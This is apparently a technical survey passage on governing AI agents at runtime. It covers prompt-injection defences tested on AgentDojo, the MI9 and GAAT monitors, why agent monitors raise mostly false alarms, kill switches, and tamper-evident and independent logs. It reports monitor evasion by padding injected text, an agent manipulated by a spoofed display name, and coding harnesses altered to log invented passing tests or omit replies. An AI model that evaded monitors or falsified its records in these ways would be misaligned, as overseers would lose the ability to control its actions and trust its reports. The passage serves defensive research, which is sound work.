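The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. Progent has a language model write a list of permitted tool calls for each task and revise it as the agent learns more. A separate program checks whether each revision adds permissions and requests approval only for those that do. On AgentDojo, the set of tasks with planted prompt injections, only 6% of revisions needed approval. No attack succeeded with human review, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject any malicious recipient. When their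 system approved every request automatically, 1.0% of attacks succeeded, so even this ideal reviewer could prevent few additional attacks.

When Sapien refuses an action, it tells the agent instead of asking the user. On Toolathlon, the agent resolved 84% of refused actions within one more attempt. Tiffany and colleagues still suggest a separate confirmation step for large or irreversible actions, because a task description doesn't show how much risk the user will accept.

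Microsoft's toolkit also lets a person approve a whole plan at once. The agent declares what it intends to do, and once the person approves, the toolkit checks each action against the plan as it runs and again afterwards. Suppose a factory fault ruins 40 coats that cost $250 each. The supervisor could read the fault report, examine a few photographs and approve a plan to refund each of the 40 orders once. The supervisor can give that one decision more attention than they would give each of 40 nearly identical requests.

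But a careless approval now releases $10,000. The retailer should cap the total, set an expiry time and perhaps require a second supervisor. For refunds, it should also choose the toolkit setting that refuses an action when the agent departs from the plan. Another setting, "soft-block", sends an alert and lowers the agent's trust score but lets the action proceed. Siddique's sample code uses soft-block for an agent that can transfer funds.

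### Measured effects

The table compares results without and with each system. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports the task success rates for Progent. In τ²-bench's simulated customer-service tasks, an agent succeeds only if it leaves the records in the correct state.

| System | Model and benchmark | Attacks or violations | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | GPT-4o, AgentDojo | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | 79.4% to 76.3% without attacks; 54.0% to 61.3% under attack |
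| FORGE | GPT-4o, AgentDojo | Successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9% | 83.7% to 62.5% without attacks; 72.5% to 63.8% under attack |
| FORGE | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, τ²-bench airline | Refused an action in 22% of task and model combinations | 74.7% to 81.5% |
| FORGE | Same models, τ²-bench retail | Refused an action in 21% of combinations | 86.3% to 87.4% |
| Sapien | Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, AgentDojo | Policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks | 1 to 5 fewer of 97 tasks |
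| Sapien | Gemini 3.8 Flash, Toolathlon | Policies ruled out 65% of attacks | Within 4% of the agent without a policy |
| Gates | GPT-4o mini, τ²-bench airline | Refused an action in 33% of runs | 29.6% to 42.0% |
| Gates | GPT-5.2, τ²-bench airline | Refused an action in 17% of runs | 61.2% to 71.6% |

The results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are now mainly of historical interest, because newer models resist prompt injection better without added defences. Shi and colleagues found that attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time with no defence and 0.5% with Progent. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reran Progent with Claude Haiku 4.5, running each set of tasks twice, and no attack succeeded. Under attack, the agent completed 59.7% of the banking tasks and 88.5% of the office tasks.

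As models improve, these tests reveal less about the check, because the model may ignore the attack and leave the check with nothing to block. Tiffany and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker already controls the agent and asking whether the policy would permit any sequence of actions that achieves the attacker's goal. Their figures therefore can't be compared with the success rates of actual attacks. On AgentDojo, a simple list of permitted tools ruled out 83–87% of attacks, not far behind Sapien. On Toolathlon, where attackers could misuse tools that the task required, the list ruled out only 32%, half as many as Sapien.

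FORGE's AgentDojo results show how much useful work a strict policy can block. Its policy checked whether the user had requested an action and whether details such as the recipient came from an acceptable source. These checks stopped nearly all attacks but reduced task success by 21 percentage points. A stricter policy, which refused any consequential action once the agent had read untrusted text, reduced success to 33.2%. The retailer could hardly use that policy because its agent reads a stranger's message at the start of every task.

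In the airline tests, a gate that refused some actions helped agents succeed. Reddy and colleagues explain that the airline's tools carried out any correctly formatted request, even if the written policy forbade it. In 78% of the failures they observed with GPT-4o mini, the records ended up wrong but no tool had reported an error. The gate could refuse a forbidden cancellation and give the reason, which left the booking intact and let the agent try something else. The improvement appeared again when they repeated the GPT-4o mini test with three times as many runs, but they have not repeated the GPT-5.2 test.

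Most of the improvement came from one gate, which checked whether a booking qualified for cancellation and was right all 161 times it refused. The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 refusals. The retail tools already refused many forbidden requests, and adding gates did not improve results there. The success rate on eight retail tasks went from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. FORGE also helped much less in retail than in the airline tests. For the retailer, this suggests enforcing the $100 limit in the payment service if possible, and using a gateway for rules that the service can't enforce.

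### Permitted actions that still do harm

The results provide little evidence about agents that can run arbitrary programs, so a company whose agent can do this shouldn't expect the same protection. A rule can easily check the amount in a refund request, but it can't reliably determine what a page of code will do. Tiffany and colleagues disabled Toolathlon's general Python tool for this reason and restricted which terminal commands the agent could run.

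An agent can do damage with even a narrow tool, without breaking the rules. Singh and Srinivasa tested a coding agent that could send reports to an approved service. The rule checked only the destination, so requests that also contained a secret went through. Their studies are small and use a single model, but any rule that checks only the destination has this problem. In the Sapien tests, 82% of the AgentDojo attacks that the policies failed to rule out depended on the meaning of the content, which fixed rules couldn't judge.

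The retailer has the same problem with refunds. Suppose a customer falsely claims that a $90 coat arrived torn. The agent has a valid identity and grant, the amount is below the limit, and the order is recent, so the enforcement point correctly allows the refund. If 100 people make the same false claim, the retailer loses $9,000, and it will probably notice only by comparing refunds across many customers.

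## Detecting violations and restricting agents

An enforcement point that checks each refund separately will let through a hundred false claims for torn $90 coats. To catch them, the retailer has to analyse its records as they arrive and respond while the claims are still coming in. The agents send telemetry, a rule or statistical monitor flags a problem, and the control plane alerts somebody, redirects the work, removes some of the agent's permissions or isolates it. Later telemetry shows whether the response worked. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) applies this feedback loop to agents that control physical machines and traces it to autonomic computing, an older field of research on self-managing computer systems.

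The loop can't prevent the first few false claims, but it can limit the loss. If the retailer spots the pattern after ten claims, it saves $8,100 of the $9,000.

When another firm's agent supplies only logs, the only option is the loop of detecting violations and then restricting the agent. A retailer that finds a violation in the logs of a courier's parcel-tracking agent can close the agent's account on the retailer's order database, but it has to ask the courier to stop the agent itself. If the logs arrive once a day, a violation may continue for a day before the retailer notices.

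### MI9

Wang and colleagues at Barclays published MI9, a design for such a loop, in August 2025. MI9 records an agent's tool calls and other actions, its exchanges with people or other agents, and changes in its goals, plans and memory. It also scores each agent from 0 to 3 on twelve capabilities, such as setting its own goals or remembering past sessions, and monitors high-scoring agents more closely.

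MI9 checks sequences of events with state machines, which track how far a pattern has progressed. In one example, the machine is idle until an agent calls a bank-transfer tool, then moves to "pending approval". If a manager approves the transfer within 60 seconds, the machine accepts it. Otherwise, it reports a violation. The retailer could apply the same rule to a $250 refund, but the machine only tracks events, so a separate mechanism has to hold the money during those 60 seconds.

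Late records can also cause errors. Wang and colleagues write that events arriving too late may cause MI9 to miss a violation but never to raise a false alarm. The claim about false alarms doesn't seem right for the approval rule. If the manager approves in time but the record arrives too late, the machine will report a violation that never happened.

MI9 also looks for drift. It keeps a separate baseline for each goal, because an agent should behave differently when it handles complaints than when it answers questions about sizes. One of its measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

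JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m), with m = (p + q)/2,

where p is the share of each type of event in the baseline and q is its share in recent activity. The result is 0 if the two patterns are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Suppose the retailer's agent normally makes 80% of its tool calls to read orders, 15% to send emails and 5% to issue refunds. This week the shares are 70%, 15% and 15%. The share of refunds has tripled, but the divergence is only about 0.02. The retailer can't judge that number without knowing how much it usually varies, so MI9 sets its thresholds from past variation. It treats drift as a reason to look more closely, not as a violation.

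MI9 has four levels of containment:

| Level | What happens to the retailer's agent |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | It keeps working, but MI9 records more and a person reviews high-risk decisions |
| Planning intervention | It finishes its current task but can't start a new plan until somebody reviews it |
| Tool restriction | It loses the refund tool but can still read orders |
| Execution isolation | It keeps running, but its tools return simulated results |

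Wang and colleagues prefer gradual restriction because a sudden stop can itself do harm. For example, a trading agent stopped halfway through its work could leave a bank exposed to losses. Isolation also needs care. If a simulated tool reports to the retailer's agent that a refund succeeded, the agent may tell a real customer that the money is on its way, so the retailer would also have to hold the agent's messages.

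Wang and colleagues report that MI9 detected 99.8% of violations across 1,033 synthetic scenarios but blocked only 57.8% of attempts. A combination of OpenTelemetry and Open Policy Agent detected 94.0% and blocked 11.6%. These figures are weak evidence of how MI9 would perform in a real company, because Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs and scored the results.

### How GAAT responds to a violation

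Pathak and Jain, who work at Apple, published Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry (GAAT) in April 2026. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they built a prototype and ran it with working agents. It handles each operation as follows:

1. The agent's software records the operation as a signed span. The fields include the time, the sending and receiving agents, the operation, the data's classification, sensitivity and jurisdiction, and its lineage.
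2. A central service checks the signature, looks for copies of old events, adds the agent's history and checks whether any expected events are missing.
3. A policy engine applies 25 rules. If they disagree, the strictest result wins.
4. An enforcement service chooses one of five responses: allow (level 0), alert (1), flag (2), redirect (3) or quarantine (4).
5. The response updates the agent's permissions and trust level, which affect later decisions.

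Data lineage, the record of where data has been, helps detect violations that involve several agents. In Pathak and Jain's example, an order agent passes a European customer's data to a shipping agent, which forwards it to an analytics agent in the United States. Checking each handover separately misses the violation, because the first has no American destination and the second doesn't show that the data came from Europe. GAAT records the whole path and checks it against the rule on data transfers.

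GAAT finds missing events with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of a process whose stages an observer can't see directly. An order agent's stages might be starting, validating, routing and confirming, each of which usually produces certain events. GAAT calculates how likely the observed sequence of events is and raises an alert if that likelihood falls below a threshold. This method detected 92.3% of omissions, while simply counting events detected 71%. Most of the omissions it missed involved unfamiliar retries and fallbacks. Pathak and Jain set the threshold at the 5th percentile for normal training sequences, so if live work resembles the training data, about one normal sequence in twenty will trigger a false alert.

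The response level depends on how serious the violation is and how many the agent has committed recently:

level = min(4, base + ⌊violations / k⌋).

The base depends on the current violation, k controls how quickly the response escalates, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. With a base of 1, five violations and k = 2, the level is 1 + ⌊2.5⌋ = 3, so GAAT redirects the operation. A sixth violation raises the level to 4, so GAAT removes the agent from the messaging system, cancels its tool tokens and blocks its network connections.

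Violations count only if they fall within a recent time window. If the window is an hour, an agent that makes one unapproved refund every 90 minutes never has more than one violation in the window, so its level never rises above 1. The retailer would need a longer window or a separate running total to catch it.

GAAT also has a circuit breaker, which quarantines an agent immediately if it commits more than 3k violations within a quarter of the window. With k = 2 and an hour-long window, this means seven violations in 15 minutes. By these formulas, the breaker acts sooner than the ordinary formula only when the base is 0. When the base is 1, the ordinary formula reaches level 4 at the sixth violation, before the breaker trips. The manual reset is more useful, because the agent can't regain its permissions just because old violations have dropped out of the window.

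### What the GAAT test measured

Pathak and Jain tested GAAT on five agents that fulfilled online orders, one of which they had deliberately misconfigured. They ran 500 operations ten times and planted 25 violations in each run.

| System | Violations prevented | Harmless operations wrongly restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard without automatic enforcement | 27.1% | 0.0% |
| Cedar rules | 76.8% | 2.5% |
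| Guardrails on each agent | 78.8% | 4.2% |
| Central gateway | 89.4% | 1.8% |
| GAAT | 98.3% | 0.9% |

The other systems had no access to GAAT's lineage data. Pathak and Jain justify this by saying that lineage is part of GAAT's contribution. The test is therefore a reasonable comparison of complete packages, but it doesn't show whether a gateway with the same data would have done as well. They also ran the competitors on default settings. The planted violations were of four known types, so the results don't show how GAAT would handle an attacker who tried to avoid detection.

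The meaning of "prevented" is a bigger problem. Pathak and Jain define it as blocking a violation before the operation finishes. They credit their dashboard with preventing 27.1% of violations, but it took about 15 seconds to detect a violation and had no automatic enforcement, so it couldn't block anything.

GAAT's own timing raises the same doubt. Its median response took 127 milliseconds, but Pathak and Jain measured from the end of the span, when the recorded step is normally over. GAAT might still prevent harm that takes several steps. For instance, if it detects the handover to the shipping agent, it could stop the data from reaching the United States. It couldn't stop a $250 refund this way, because the refund would already have been paid.

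In a second evaluation, on 12,000 traces without planted violations, Pathak and Jain report that GAAT prevented 99.7% of violations. They list about 37 failures, which is 0.3% of the traces, so they seem to have divided by the number of traces instead of the number of violations. If 600 of the traces had contained a violation, for example, GAAT would have prevented about 94%.

Pathak and Jain also state mathematical guarantees and test them in 10,000 simulations. One guarantee is that an agent's response level settles within a fixed time, which it did in 97.37% of runs, or 99.91% with the circuit breaker. In most of the failures, violations were more frequent than the guarantee assumes.

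Another guarantee limits the probability of wrongly quarantining an agent to ε + (1 − ε)δ, where ε is the rate of noise in the data and δ is the false-positive rate. With ε = 2% and δ = 1.1%, the limit is about 3.1%. This limit held in only 84.38% of simulations, because the formula assumes independent errors and the simulated errors often occurred together. Errors could easily cluster in practice too, since a faulty update to the software that labels personal data would mislabel many records at once. A corrected formula that accounts for this correlation held in 96.1% of simulations.

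### Why most alarms may be false

Like the language-model judge that screened the retailer's emails, a detector with a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. If π is the share of tasks that contain a violation, d the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of harmless tasks that it flags, then the share of alarms that are correct is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

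In GAAT's main test, 5% of operations were violations. At that rate, about 85% of alarms would be correct for a detector that catches 98.3% of violations and flags 0.9% of harmless operations. If the retailer's agent handles 100,000 tasks a month and 100 of them contain a violation, the same detector would catch about 98 violations and flag about 900 harmless tasks, so only about one alarm in ten would be correct.

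The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on the false-positive rate. Pathak and Jain report a rate of 0.9% in their main comparison but 0.14% in another test with the same share of violations. At 0.14%, about 41% of the retailer's alarms would be correct.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that when intrusions are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. He imagined a small network that produced a million audit records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would have to flag no more than one in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be correct. He expected staff to ignore a system that was usually wrong, even if they had time to investigate every alarm.

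Tests of agent monitors often hide this problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One of the paper's own detectors rated a hijacked session as more suspicious than a harmless one 88% of the time, but if 2% of sessions contained attacks, it would raise 12 false alarms for every correct one. The paper also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's goal. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as that model and the same 2% attack rate, 32% of alarms would be correct on one benchmark and 5.4% on another.

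Detectors trained on past traces also perform poorly when the data changes. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names to simulate unfamiliar tools, the same detector's false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. Detectors trained on one benchmark did no better than chance on another. An attacker might also evade them. Adding 1,200 characters to the injected text reduced the share of attacks the detector caught from 77% to 3%, although the researchers didn't test whether the longer injections would still work on an agent.

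The retailer should therefore match its response to the strength of the evidence. An alarm with a one-in-ten chance of being correct may justify holding a refund for review, but not isolating the agent. Pathak and Jain found that graduated responses reduced false positives. When they allowed GAAT only to permit or deny, its false-positive rate rose from 1.1% to 8.9% because it denied borderline cases.

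GAAT's escalation formula counts false alarms as violations and uses the number of violations rather than their share of the agent's tasks. At a false-positive rate of 0.9%, a retailer's agent that handles 1,400 tasks an hour during a sale would collect more than 12 false alarms an hour. With a base of 1, k = 2 and an hour-long window, six are enough for quarantine, so the retailer would lose its agent on its busiest day. Dividing the violation count by the number of tasks would avoid this.

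### Stopping an agent

If an alarm is correct and the retailer decides to stop its payments agent, the stop command itself needs protection. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. The retailer should authenticate whoever gives the command and carry out the command with controls that the agent can't change.

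*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes one such control, a kill switch that the system checks before authorising each action. Like checking every grant with the authorisation server, checking the switch lets the system stop an agent at its next action.

A kill switch doesn't reach work that the agent has already passed on. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why each of the usual steps is insufficient by itself:

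| Evidence that the agent has stopped | What may still happen |
|---|---|
| The task service acknowledges a cancellation | Sub-agents and queued jobs continue |
| The agent's process ends | Scheduled jobs and tasks on other machines continue |
| The authorisation server revokes the agent's token | Other services complete requests they have already accepted, or accept credentials derived from the token |

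Zhu and Wang propose retiring the original authority, after which every service that could act on it, such as the payment provider, must refuse any new action that depends on it. The system must also account for messages in transit between services. In their tests, a scheduled action still went through when they only cancelled the task or only retired the authority, but it was blocked when the service also refused it. If a service can't report what it has accepted, the result is "indeterminate", and the system must not treat a timeout as proof that the agent has stopped. They also warn against shutting down everything the agent has used, because a shared sub-agent may be doing work that somebody else authorised.

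Cutting off an agent's network access has similar gaps. GAAT's quarantine relies on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, the network software determines whether a new rule closes existing connections, and Kubernetes doesn't report when the rule takes effect.

The stop buttons in agent frameworks don't always stop an agent's actions. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six frameworks, and in all six, a tool could complete its action after the framework reported that it had cancelled the run. Five of the six let a developer require approval before an action, but in all five, pausing one action didn't pause others that the agent had requested at the same time. If the retailer's agent requested a $250 refund and an email confirming it at the same time, the framework would send the email while the refund waited for the supervisor's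 approval, which the supervisor might then refuse.

Khan ran live models on tasks designed to allow this failure, and it occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs. It didn't occur on more natural customer-service tasks, because the models made changes one at a time. An external gate that every action had to pass through blocked all the failures he measured and added about a millisecond to each change. He couldn't run these tests on closed platforms hosted by vendors, so a company that rents an agent may have to rely on the vendor's description of what the stop button does.

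To stop an agent permanently, the retailer should remove its identity as well as revoke its access, but keep a copy of its registry entry for auditors. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that an agent may keep its registration and trust relationships after a company revokes its access, and that someone could later exploit them.

### Half-finished work and actions that can't be undone

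Stopping an agent can interrupt a task halfway. If the stop comes after the payment provider has issued the $250 refund but before the confirmation arrives, an agent that takes over the task might refund the customer again, as can happen after a timed-out request.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of lost confirmation on 12 business tasks. Agents that simply retried duplicated the action in 53% of trials. These agents used two small Llama models, so stronger models may do better. Attaching an identifying key to each request reduced the figure only to 45%, because just three of the 12 services used the keys to recognise repeats. Those three had no duplicates. The retailer should therefore check with the payment provider before anyone retries the refund.

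Undoing completed steps is harder. Database designers developed an approach called a saga, which divides a long transaction into small ones and gives each its own compensating operation. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies this idea to agents. For a mistaken refund, the retailer's options might be:

| Completed step | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the order as refunded | Restore the earlier status | Nothing, if nobody has used the record since |
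| Pay the customer $250 | Ask her to return it | She may refuse or have spent it |
| Email her a confirmation | Send a correction | She has read the first email |
| Email her another customer's address | None | She knows the address |

Tallam would classify actions by whether the company can compensate for them, and would allow those it can't only if a policy explicitly authorises them. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, whoever is undoing the action must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and outsiders must not have seen or acted on the change. The leaked address fails the last condition, so the retailer can't fully undo the leak even with good backups.

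Restoring a backup can also destroy later work. If the retailer restores yesterday's copy of an order, it may delete the new delivery address the customer entered this morning. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a whole file after an agent's edit, they recovered the original text but erased changes somebody else had made since. Merging the two versions kept later changes to other paragraphs, but overlapping edits still needed a separate decision.

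Companies often can't tell in advance which of an agent's actions they can undo. Waghmare and Sufi drafted severity ratings for 536 tools and put 115 of the 203 that change something in the most severe class. When one of them reviewed a sample with an AI system's help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were more severe than the draft. Few systems offer any way to undo an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

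A less disruptive precaution is to delay actions that can't be undone. If the retailer holds each outgoing email for ten seconds, a monitor that responds in 127 milliseconds has time to stop it. Customers would hardly notice the delay. The hold wouldn't help against the false claims for torn coats, which may take days to form a pattern.

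## Making records trustworthy

Anyone who investigates the false claims for torn coats will rely on the agent's logs, which the retailer keeps and may have reasons to change. Suppose the retailer's gateway refuses a $250 refund, an engineer switches the gateway to log-only mode to clear a backlog, and the agent then issues the refund. When an auditor asks about the payment, someone may be tempted to replace the log entry for the engineer's change with a false one showing a supervisor's approval.

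A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and completeness if it contains every relevant event. Cryptography can establish integrity with little overhead, but completeness depends much more on who writes the log.

### Building a tamper-evident log

A tamper-evident log doesn't stop people from changing entries, but it lets others detect the change. The retailer's log has three entries:

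1. The gateway refused a $250 refund on order 51907.
2. An engineer switched the gateway to log-only mode.
3. The agent refunded $250 on order 51907.

The simplest protection is a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

h₁ = H(r₁), h₂ = H(h₁ ∥ r₂), h₃ = H(h₂ ∥ r₃).

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the entries, H is the hash function and ∥ means joining two pieces of data. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents.

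Suppose the three hashes begin 4f1a, 92c7 and d03e. If somebody changes entry 2 to "A supervisor approved the refund", its hash becomes 7b58, which doesn't match the stored 92c7. If they replace 92c7 with 7b58, the hash of entry 3 no longer matches. But somebody with full access to the log can recompute that hash too, leaving a valid chain with a false history. This change is detectable only if someone else has kept a copy of d03e.

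The logging software can also sign each hash with a secret key. An intruder who edits the log without having the key can recompute the hashes but can't sign them. The retailer has the key, so it can still rewrite its own log.

An intruder who takes over the logging machine also gets the key. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect the entries already written. For each entry, the machine hashes the previous key to get a new one, then deletes the previous key. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so an intruder who arrives after entry 2 can't recover the keys for entries 1 and 2. A trusted machine that knows the first key can recompute the others and check the log. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, an earlier version of this work, acknowledges that no method can protect later entries, because the intruder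 controls what the machine logs.

Checking a hash chain means working through it entry by entry. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, made this much faster with a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. If a, b and c are the hashes of the three entries and □ marks an empty place, the root is

H(H(a ∥ b) ∥ H(c ∥ □)).

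To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the retailer gives the auditor the entry, a and H(c ∥ □). The auditor hashes the entry to get b, combines it with the other two values and compares the result with the root. The auditor doesn't need to see entries 1 and 3. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach produced a proof of 3 kilobytes, where a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes. Their trees also let a company prove that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's, without sending either log.

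Unlike Schneier and Kelsey, Crosby and Wallach assumed that the company keeping the log might itself be dishonest. The remedy is to give somebody else a checkpoint, which is a signed copy of the latest root. The next table shows which changes each addition exposes if the retailer gave out a checkpoint after entry 3 and the change came later. The Merkle tree has no column because it exposes the same changes as the chain with less work.

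| Change | Hash chain | Chain and signatures | Chain, signatures and outside checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder rewrites entry 2 without recomputing the hashes | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| An intruder without the key rewrites entry 2 and recomputes the hashes | Missed | Exposed | Exposed |
| The retailer rewrites entry 2, recomputes the hashes and signs them again | Missed | Missed | Exposed |
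| Someone deletes entry 3 | Missed | Missed | Exposed |
| The retailer wrote a false entry 2 from the start | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The retailer never wrote entry 2 | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A checkpoint protects only the entries it covers. If the retailer lodges one every midnight, it has until midnight to rewrite the day's events. It could also keep two logs and give its auditor a checkpoint from one and its bank a checkpoint from the other. Each log would be valid by itself, so somebody has to compare the checkpoints to detect this. *NovaFabric* reports that the designers of Certificate Transparency, a public logging system for website certificates, recognised this risk but left the method of comparison to others. Later researchers proposed that a group of independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before anyone relies on it.

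These methods add little delay, storage or expense. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) combined a hash chain, Merkle trees and checkpoints on a public blockchain in *Agent Flight Recorder*. In tests on synthetic agent logs, their system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and split history, with no false alarms. It added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and publishing a checkpoint for every 100 events cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. They recommend a blockchain only when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on a neutral party in advance, which might be the case if the retailer and the courier argue over who tore the coat. For internal audits, they consider a hash chain sufficient if it is kept on storage that nobody can overwrite.

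### Valid chains and false records

The last two rows of the table matter most to an auditor who distrusts the retailer. *Mandato* (2026), which describes a chained log of agents' decisions with outside timestamps, says an auditor can verify "completeness and integrity without trusting the operator". The cryptography supports this claim only for decisions that entered the log before a checkpoint. Bindschaedler and colleagues are more careful and say their system doesn't aim to provide completeness. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) includes a proof that a company can't establish that it broke no rule just by signing, chaining and checkpointing its own entries.

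*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks, mostly for coding, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had an append-only log, but the framework wrote it itself, and the other thirteen lacked even that. A language model scored the frameworks and had to quote the relevant code. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that qualified. People checked some of the audit's other findings but not this one. The audit excluded Claude Code because its source code isn't public.

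Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to the records of aider, a coding agent, and made it write false records as it worked. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it recorded the model as saying that every test had passed, which the model had never said. The hash chain verified on all 28 records because it covered whatever aider wrote.

Careful readers might be expected to notice such changes. To find out, Dai and colleagues took 115 records of coding tasks and made one change to a copy of each, by removing, rewriting or inventing a message or a tool result. They kept revising the changes until a strong model, shown both versions side by side, couldn't reliably pick out the altered one. Then they showed readers one version at a time:

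| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected the most alterations, but it also flagged about two in five unaltered records as suspicious. The same three models correctly identified the bug the coding agent was working on in 74% to 91% of runs, so they interpreted the records well. They were much worse at judging their evidence. When asked which of their quotations were supported by more than the agent's own words, all three overestimated the share, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

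Asking Claude directly whether a record was faithful helped it catch invented statements but not omissions. It flagged all 14 aider records that contained the invented statement. It flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest records, so it could hardly tell incomplete records from honest ones. An invented test result may look suspicious because no output supports it, while a missing reply leaves nothing to examine.

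Records can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three together, SWE-agent rejects all of them and prompts the model to send just one, but it doesn't save the model's reply or its own rejection message. It does the same when a call contains an argument it doesn't accept. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, SWE-agent's records lacked 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, spread across 19 runs. SWE-agent never carried out the rejected calls, but an auditor would still want to know about them. If the retailer's harness worked this way, a prompt injection could make the model request ten improper refunds at once, and the log wouldn't show the attempt.

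### Comparing two records of the same run

Dai and colleagues discovered SWE-agent's omissions by keeping a separate record, which they call a ledger. A process outside the harness logged every message between the harness and the model, each program the agent started, and each file that changed. Software then compared the ledger with the harness's own record. The harness left out any message that appears only in the ledger, and it invented or rewrote any message that appears only in its own record.

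This comparison caught all 28 of aider's false records. In the most convincing test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before running three coding agents with GPT-5.5. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It did report missing tool calls in 15 of SWE-agent's unaltered records, but those reports were correct. Every unaltered record failed when the researchers compared it with the ledger from a different run, so lenient rules don't explain the absence of false alarms.

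An earlier test caught 109 of another 115 altered records, but its false-alarm rate is harder to interpret. The comparison wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records when it used only the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand. After they added exceptions for material that harnesses themselves legitimately write, it flagged one. A company that adopts the method should expect to do some similar work for each new log format.

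The researchers also gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to invent entries that would escape them. The rules caught all 65 entries with new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same run. A stricter rule, which lets each logged message account for only one entry, caught all the repeats in a second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 honest records from one coding agent. The original rule had flagged none of them.

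The ledger doesn't verify the prompts that a harness writes, and it can't check the text of a run's final tool result, which never goes back to the model. A harness could also give the model and the log the same false result. When Dai and colleagues made a harness report failed tests as passed, the messages in the ledger contained the same false reports. The ledger still exposed all 11 of them, because it had separately logged the failure code that each test program returned. The retailer would have no such code for a refund, so it would need the payment provider's records to detect a similar false report.

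Dai and colleagues tested five coding agents on fourteen tasks of at most seven minutes each, and assumed that whoever runs the ledger is honest. To check this, they retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the main GPT-5.5 test, and every one matched the ledger exactly. In later runs with two other coding agents, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls, so this outside check may not always be available.

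### Who could keep the other record

The retailer could get a separate record in several ways, and each depends on different people:

| Source | Who must cooperate | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Log from the retailer's own gateway | The retailer's security team | Staff who alter the gateway's log to match the harness's |
| Log from a gateway run by another company | That company | Collusion between the two companies |
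| Receipts signed by the services the agent uses | Each service, a public log and its witnesses | A service that signs false receipts or withholds true ones |
| Facts signed before an action | Each source of a required fact, and the service that checks them | A source that signs a false statement, or a checking service that acts without the evidence |

A gateway log is the easiest to obtain, since the retailer may already have one. It would reveal an agent that tampers with its own harness, or a harness that sends tool calls but leaves them out of its own log. It is much less useful to an auditor who distrusts the retailer. Pipelock, a commercial product, signs records of an agent's actions with separate software, but the operator runs that software. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) notes that Pipelock plans to add signing by an independent company but has not yet done so.

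Figuera argues that the service receiving a call should keep the record, because it sees the call and usually has less reason to hide it. Bank statements already do this for payments. His protocol, Sello, would extend the idea to any service an agent uses:

1. The agent presents a token that contains a public encryption key belonging to its owner. The token's issuer has signed it, so nobody can substitute another key.
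2. The payment provider checks the token and issues the refund.
3. The provider writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the outcome, and hashes of the request and response.
4. It encrypts the receipt for the owner, signs it and publishes it in a public Merkle log with independent witnesses.
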